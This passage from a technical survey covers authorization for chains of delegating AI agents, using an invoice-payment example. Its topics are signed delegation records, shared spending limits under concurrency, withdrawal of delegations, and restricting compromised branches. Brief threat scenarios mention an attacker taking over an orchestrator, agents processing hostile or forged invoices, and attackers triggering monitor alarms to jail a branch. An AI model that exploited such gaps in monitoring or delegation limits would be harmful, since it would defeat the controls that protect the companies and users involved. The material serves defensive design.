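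The second record shows who delegated to whom. In the simplest version, each agent's host signs its own record, which links to the previous one. An attacker who steals B's key can then sign a false record that P ordered a transfer. In Liu and Yu's co-signed version, P's host must also sign the handover. They prove that an attacker with only B's key has a negligible chance of faking the handover, because that would require forging P's signature, though an attacker with both keys can still fake it.

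To check their code, Liu and Yu altered records in 27,000 ways, such as removing an agent from the middle of the path, and the software accepted none of the altered records. They also ran 30 tasks with a local language model, a tool and two agents communicating over A2A. Co-signing raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. Co-signing also requires P's host to be online during the handover, which fails if the host doesn't respond.

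B can also use the co-signature before the payment by refusing any order that P's host hasn't signed. The receipt for an output is useful mainly afterwards.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) design a broader system in which each agent has an identity card that separately identifies its developer, its code, its operator and where it runs. Each action goes into a log entry that includes a hash of the previous entry and is signed with the agent's protected key. This would make it hard for an operator to deny later that its agent made a payment. The design has no published proofs or measurements so far, and a signed entry doesn't show that the action was right.

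### Conditions that the recipient can ignore

The company can attach conditions to P's request, but it must rely on B's software to apply them. The broker and AgentCap can enforce their limits because they control access to the tools. The company controls nothing between B and the bank because B uses its own credential.

The bank could enforce the limits if the money came from the company's account and the bank required a token naming the payee and amount. If B pays from its own account and bills the company, the company can only refuse to pay the bill. The company has even less control over data. Once B has received a supplier contract with the condition "delete after use", the company can't verify that no copy remains. It has to rely on a contract with B, on B's reputation, or on sending less data.

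Approvals have the same problem. Reece proposes writing into the delegated authority when a person must approve an action. Later agents could make that requirement stricter but not remove it. P then couldn't hide from B that finance must approve a new supplier, but B could still pay without checking.

If B has never dealt with the company before, it has to find the company's public key and confirm that the key really belongs to that company. Reece treats these as separate problems. A public directory can solve the first automatically, but the second requires someone to connect the key to a real organisation at some point, because a false company could also have valid signatures.

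### What the chain reveals

B could avoid some of these checks by asking the company's server about each request. But every payment would then depend on the server being available, and the server would receive information about when and where its agents are active. Reece therefore wants recipients to be able to decide from the token and locally stored information.

But then the token has to contain more. The full chain in the example would show B the user's name, the company's internal agents and the 5,000 euro budget. Even the 3,000 euro limit in P's token is sensitive, because a supplier that saw the limit would know how much it could charge. If B passes the token on, B's contractors learn the same things.

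Two drafts would let the sender hide part of this information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate formats that disclose the whole chain, a selection, or only the current actor. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026) proposes credentials that reveal some attributes and withhold others. In either case, B can't judge a hidden hop itself, so it has to trust whoever checked it.

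For the invoice, the company could check the chain itself and send B a token that covers only this transfer and contains the amount, account, reference, expiry time and P's key. B would learn little more than any bank transfer reveals, and it wouldn't need the supplier register. B would have to trust the company's signature, which is reasonable because the company loses the money if its check was wrong.

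This works less well when a mistake would harm someone else. A hospital may be liable if it releases a patient's records without the patient's agreement, so a signature from the requesting company is not enough. The hospital needs proof that the patient granted access, which requires learning who the patient is and what they agreed to.

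## Shared limits, simultaneous agents and withdrawn permission

Suppose O has many invoices to settle and shares them between P and a second payment agent, P2. It gives each a limit of 3,000 euros out of the user's 5,000. Both grants are narrower than O's own, so they satisfy the rule of attenuation. At 15:30, each agent asks to pay 3,000 euros. Both checks read an unspent balance and return "allow", so 6,000 euros leave the account.

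Narrowing doesn't prevent this, because a theorem like Blast Radius Monotonicity only compares each agent with its delegator and doesn't consider the combined blast radius of two agents working at the same time.

### Grants that add up to too much, and checks that go stale

The run contains two separate faults. One is that the grants add up to 6,000 euros, which would be a problem even if the agents never acted at the same time. P could pay at 15:00 and P2 at 16:00, and a check of only each agent's own limit would allow both payments.

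O could avoid this by giving P 3,000 euros and P2 2,000. The agents then don't need to coordinate, but one can run out of money while the other has some left. If P2's invoices come to 2,500 euros and P's to 1,000, P2 has to stop before paying all of its invoices, even though the user's limit would cover both agents' totals. The company could instead let both agents draw on one shared total, so that each check counts every payment made under the user's grant.

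A shared total doesn't prevent overspending if the total changes between the check and the payment. Two checks can both read zero before the system records either payment, even when a single agent sends both. If P has a limit of 3,000 euros and sends two payments of 2,000 euros at the same moment, each check finds enough money left.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, meaning that a system acts on a permission after the facts it was based on have changed. A database's usual safeguards may miss the problem because the two payments can come from different accounts and change different records, and so conflict only through the total that the policy reads.

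### How MasuGate ties a decision to its effect

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, prevents the facts from changing between the decision and the payment. It relies on a provider, a trusted component that stores the relevant facts and carries out the action. In the invoice run, this could be the company's payment service. The provider declares which facts a policy may read and which facts each action changes. It also names each group of facts, which is called a scope. All payments under the user's grant would share one scope, such as "spending under this grant".

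P's request would go through these steps:

1. P's host sends the agent's identity, the action, its arguments, and a key that stays the same if the host has to try again.
2. MasuGate looks up the scopes of all the facts that the policy will read or the payment will change.
3. It locks those scopes. P2's request needs the same scope, so it waits, while requests with other scopes continue.
4. It evaluates the policy against the current total.
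5. If the policy allows the payment, MasuGate commits the payment and the new total in a single database transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. If the policy refuses, only the refusal goes on record.
6. It releases the lock and returns the result. P never receives a permission that it could use later.

The aim is a property that Peng and Wu call policy-state serializability. Agents may run at the same time, but the outcome must match some order in which they ran one after another, with each decision based on the facts just before its effect. For a spending limit, with Sᵢ as the total before request i:

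decisionᵢ = policy(requestᵢ, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ + amountᵢ if the decision is "allow", and Sᵢ otherwise

If P comes first, its payment raises the total from 0 to 3,000 euros. The policy then refuses P2's request because it would raise the total to 6,000. If P2 comes first, the policy refuses P's request instead.

Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate has this property if the provider's declarations cover every fact involved and those facts change only through MasuGate. The guarantee fails if a declaration omits a scope or a clerk edits the total directly in the database.

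A lock suits decisions that take milliseconds. If P's payment has to wait an hour for approval, MasuGate can instead reserve the amount, which immediately deducts it from the shared total. P2 then sees 2,000 euros available and can use them. If finance approves, the payment uses up the reservation, and if finance refuses, the money returns to the total.

### What MasuGate prevented and what it cost

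In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that covered 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. The policy engine Cedar, which received the current total with each request, allowed an average of 80.8. Cedar exceeded the budget because Peng and Wu connected it to the database in a way that made payment a separate step after the decision, not because of a fault in its rules.

Peng and Wu then measured speed with 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 scopes. They compared their method with a single lock for all transfers and with a transaction that had the policy written by hand into the payment code. All three methods enforced the policy correctly. Figures marked "about" are calculated from ratios that Peng and Wu report.

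| Method | Transfers per second, no added work | With 10 ms of work inside each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| one lock for everything | about 102 | 52.7 |
| hand-written transaction | 88.8 | about 93 |
| MasuGate with scoped locks | 88.9 | 86.4 |

MasuGate was slower than the single lock when transfers were very short but 64% faster when they took longer. Although reservations added bookkeeping, MasuGate was still 21% faster than the lock at 10 milliseconds.

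The hand-written transaction performed about as well as MasuGate, but every policy change means editing trusted payment code. Five sample changes, such as adding a risk score, required changing 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version. MasuGate required changing four, plus 18 lines of policy. Line counts are a rough measure, but a mistake in payment code can do more damage than a mistake in a rule that an auditor can read.

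The last test was a scripted purchasing process without a language model. It had 256 purchases, shared budgets and stock, and delays for reasoning and approval. With MasuGate, about 71 purchases went through on average, all of them valid. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, about 72 went through, but nearly 13 of those relied on outdated facts. The toolkit's own cost counter never exceeded its limit, because it checks and charges in one step. The errors came from team budgets and stock, which the toolkit checked before a separate program updated them.

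All these tests ran on one database, with workloads that Peng and Wu designed to cause conflicts, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often agents conflict in real companies.

### Admitting one request at a time

The single lock in Peng and Wu's comparison is a form of serialised admission, in which the system finishes one request before it evaluates the next. The lock doesn't require anyone to declare scopes, so there is no risk of omitting one. It also meets the one-at-a-time condition of Muruaga's theorem about prohibited combinations.

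This is probably fast enough for the invoice run. Even the slower rate of 52.7 transfers per second comes to about 190,000 an hour, far more than most companies make.

A queue causes problems when one action in it takes a long time. Peng and Wu made one transfer wait a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget arrived. When the system kept the lock during the wait, none of the unrelated transfers finished before the approval came. When it released the lock and checked again afterwards, all 16 finished, but the competing transfer had used the money and the approved transfer failed. When it reserved the money for the waiting transfer, all 16 finished, the system immediately refused the competing transfer, and the approved transfer went through.

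Under heavy load, with 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second approval period when the system used reservations, compared with 18.0% when it only checked again at the end. But in that test, checking again invalidated every pending approval.

A company with modest traffic could therefore use one queue for all payments and add reservations for those that need approval. It would need scopes only once the queue became a bottleneck.

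### When the bank is outside the transaction

MasuGate's guarantee covers a payment recorded in the company's own database. The bank can't take part in that database transaction, so the total might change without a transfer, or a transfer might go through without changing the total. Peng and Wu outline a remedy but leave its design and testing to future work. The company would reserve the amount and save a record of the intended transfer with a fixed identifier before contacting the bank. The bank's answer would determine whether the reservation is used up or released.

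If no answer comes, the amount should stay reserved. Zhou and Zhang point out that the original request may have succeeded, so the company can't treat the money as available until it has asked the bank. They also note that after a timeout, an agent might split the payment in two or switch to a different tool, so the new requests wouldn't match the original. The company could reduce this risk by giving each invoice one identifier that every attempt to pay it must use.

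### Withdrawing permission from a chain

At 17:00 the user cancels the task. Inside the company, the withdrawal can take effect without a message to every agent. P is authorized to do only what everyone in the chain is authorized to do, so once the decision point marks the user's grant as withdrawn, P's next request fails.

Stopping B is harder because it may hold a signed token that stays valid until 18:00 even after the user cancels. Either the company has to notify B, or B has to check that the permission still stands before each payment, or the token has to be short-lived.

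What the withdrawal can still prevent depends on how far each payment has got:

| Payment at 17:00 | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| P hasn't requested it | refuse the request |
| reserved but not sent | cancel it and release the money |
| waiting in B's queue | ask B to remove it |
| submitted to the bank | ask the bank to stop it |
| sent, outcome unknown | block further attempts, ask the bank, keep the amount reserved |
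| completed | ask the recipient to return the money |

Zhou and Zhang stress that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted. The company therefore needs a list of pending payments as well as a list of valid grants.

### A shared agent with another valid path

Delegations don't always form a single chain. Suppose O uses V to compare accounts with the supplier register, and V delegates record searches to an agent called L. A second orchestrator, O2, handles refunds and also uses V:

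```
user -> O  -> R
        O  -> P -> B   (another company)
        O  -> V -> L
user -> O2 -> V -> L
```

If O's delegation to V ends, V should keep working for O2. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who loses access when someone withdraws a delegation. With G as the graph of delegations, e as the withdrawn link, and reach(G) as all the agents that some path connects to an original grantor such as the user, the agents that lose access are

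reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had a path before and have none afterwards. A computer can find them quickly by searching the graph once with the link and once without it. Two simpler methods give different results:

| Withdrawn | Agents that lose access under VERA | If the system cuts everything below the link | If it does so only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| O to V | none | V, L | V, L |
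| user to O | O, R, P, B | O, R, P, B, V, L | O, R, P, V, L |
| O to V and O2 to V | V, L | V, L | V, L |

Revoking every permission below the link stops the refunds unnecessarily. Revoking only those inside the company also stops the refunds unnecessarily, and it leaves B with authority it should have lost.

In the last row, withdrawing either link to V alone removes no agents, so a system that handles the two withdrawals separately and combines the results wrongly removes none. It has to remove both links before searching the graph. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of such batches. These batches are most likely in an emergency, when a company withdraws many delegations at once.

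Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 13 of which had an agent with more than one delegator. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cutting everything below the link gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and cutting only within one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. VERA was right every time, but that is because the results were judged by its own definition. The simpler methods' error rates are more informative, although Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves.

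B's company can verify a withdrawal without the company's server. It receives the list of agents that lose access, a signed surviving path for every other agent, and a signed list of the delegations that each removed agent had accepted. This last list prevents the sender from hiding a delegation that is still valid. Verification took about 230 milliseconds for 1,000 agents, and B's company would run it once per withdrawal, not for every payment. The proof covers only the withdrawals that have arrived, and VERA does not include a way to deliver them.

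VERA's rule also assumes that any one valid path is enough. If a payment agent needs approval from two departments, losing either approval should stop it, which requires a different formula. V keeps its access through O2 but shouldn't use that access to finish O's cancelled job, so a check on V's requests has to identify which path each request relies on.

### Restricting a branch when an agent looks compromised

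An agent may no longer seem trustworthy even though nobody has withdrawn any permission. If an attacker takes over O at 16:00, P's credentials are still valid and its limits unchanged. For such cases, *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes keeping P's grant but reducing what P can do.

Their model ties each request to the specific delegation path it relies on, which would also keep V from using O2's delegation for O's job. It distinguishes between D, everything the path entitles the agent to do, and E, what the agent may do right now:

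E = D ∩ C ∩ K

C depends on whether the affected branch of the workflow is in the normal, restricted or "jail" state. A jailed branch might be able to read diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate. K contains the actions the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. Since E is an intersection, a change in condition can never give an agent more than its original grant.

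A report of trouble with one agent can affect agents both above and below it in the delegation chain. If a monitor reports that O is compromised, the policy can let P keep reading but stop it from paying. If the monitor reports that B has processed hostile text, P's work on this task also comes under review, while its other tasks continue.

The forged invoice shows why the definition of a branch matters. R reads the invoice but isn't on the path from the user to P, so a report about R that reaches O affects P's payments only if the policy treats the whole invoice run as one branch or records that P's work depends on R's list. Too narrow a definition would let P pay, while too broad a one would stop unrelated work.

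If a required report is missing or too old, the model denies the request. New reports take effect at the next request and don't interrupt an action already running.

Khan and Syed argue for five properties, including that E never exceeds D, and work through six situations in a chain of a user and three agents. Most of the properties follow directly from the definitions. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that only a direct comparison could show that their approach has an advantage over a well-configured policy engine that already receives information about the whole chain.

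The model also leaves out how to detect the compromise, which is arguably the harder part. The DynaTrust experiments showed that isolating agents on first suspicion can disrupt a lot of harmless work. Agent-ZTA would limit the effects of a false alarm to one branch but couldn't detect that the alarm was false. An attacker might send hostile invoices just to have the payment branch jailed.

### Results from access that has since been withdrawn

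Suppose the company withdraws R's access to the mailbox at 16:00. R can't open any more invoices, but O already has R's list, and P may have it too. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records and still has their contents in its context after losing its credential.

Tallam, in the earlier paper on authorization propagation, describes three times at which a system can check whether access is still valid:

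- At the start of the workflow, which is simple but misses every later change.
- At each access, which catches changes but can leave a task half finished.
- Before delivering the result, which keeps a forbidden result from going out but may waste the work that produced it.

Tallam wants the company to choose between these deliberately instead of accepting its software's default. For payments, it makes sense to check both at each access and again before the transfer, because the transfer can't be undone.

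The reason for the withdrawal should determine what happens to existing results. If R lost access because its task was over, the list is still legitimate, but if R should never have had access, or if someone had tampered with the mailbox, everything based on the list is suspect. Tallam then requires a system to find every agent's results that depend on the access and to flag those that people have already received.

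A graph like FORGE's could support this search. Following its links forwards from the mailbox would find the list, O's brief and P's payments. But label creep would affect this search too, so after a few steps it might flag most of the day's work. Someone would then have to review the payments before the harmless summaries.

### Prompt withdrawal and an unreachable server

If P can pay while it has no contact with the company's server, the company can't stop those payments by withdrawing permission during that time. If P has to contact the server before each payment, an outage stops all payments. No protocol avoids this choice, but a company can limit the damage from either option.

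Parakhin, of the identity company Okta, compared four approaches in a simulation. In one scenario, an agent performed 100 actions per time step, and the server withdrew the agent's permission at the start.

| Approach | Upper limit on unauthorised actions | Result in the simulation | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| notify agents immediately | speed × network delay | 500 | the notice doesn't arrive |
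| credential with an expiry time | speed × lifetime | 6,000 | the agent continues until expiry |
| ask the server at intervals | speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | the agent stops at the next check, if it fails closed |
| credential for n actions | n | 50 | the agent continues until it has used all n |

Only the last limit does not depend on the agent's speed, which matters because agents can act much faster than people. The size of the difference depends on the settings, here a lifetime of 60 steps and n = 50. Parakhin reports that the formulas predicted every result exactly, but the calculations use a network delay of five steps for the first row and one step for the third.

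The ranking also changed between scenarios. With ten slower agents in a banking example, immediate notice allowed about 15 unauthorised actions, while the other approaches allowed 30 to 35. In a third scenario, with a sudden burst of activity, asking at intervals allowed about 11 unauthorised actions, compared with 108 for immediate notice.

For payments, an amount of money is a better unit than a number of actions, because a compromised agent can choose the most harmful actions, and a single transfer could use up the whole 5,000-euro limit. The company could reserve 500 euros each for P and P2 and keep the other 4,000 on the server. During an outage, the two agents could pay small invoices from their reserves, and larger ones would wait. Together they could never exceed 5,000 euros, and if the user cancelled during the outage, they could still spend at most 1,000 euros.

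The software must also not widen an agent's access when it loses contact. Tallam describes a production system in which a login service sometimes failed to tie a user's session to one workspace. When this happened, the system silently continued with a general login that reached beyond that workspace. No attacker was involved, and the engineers fixed the problem by making the request fail. In the invoice run, if P's host cannot read the balance, it should likewise stop at the 500 euros it already holds rather than assume that the full 5,000 euros is unspent.
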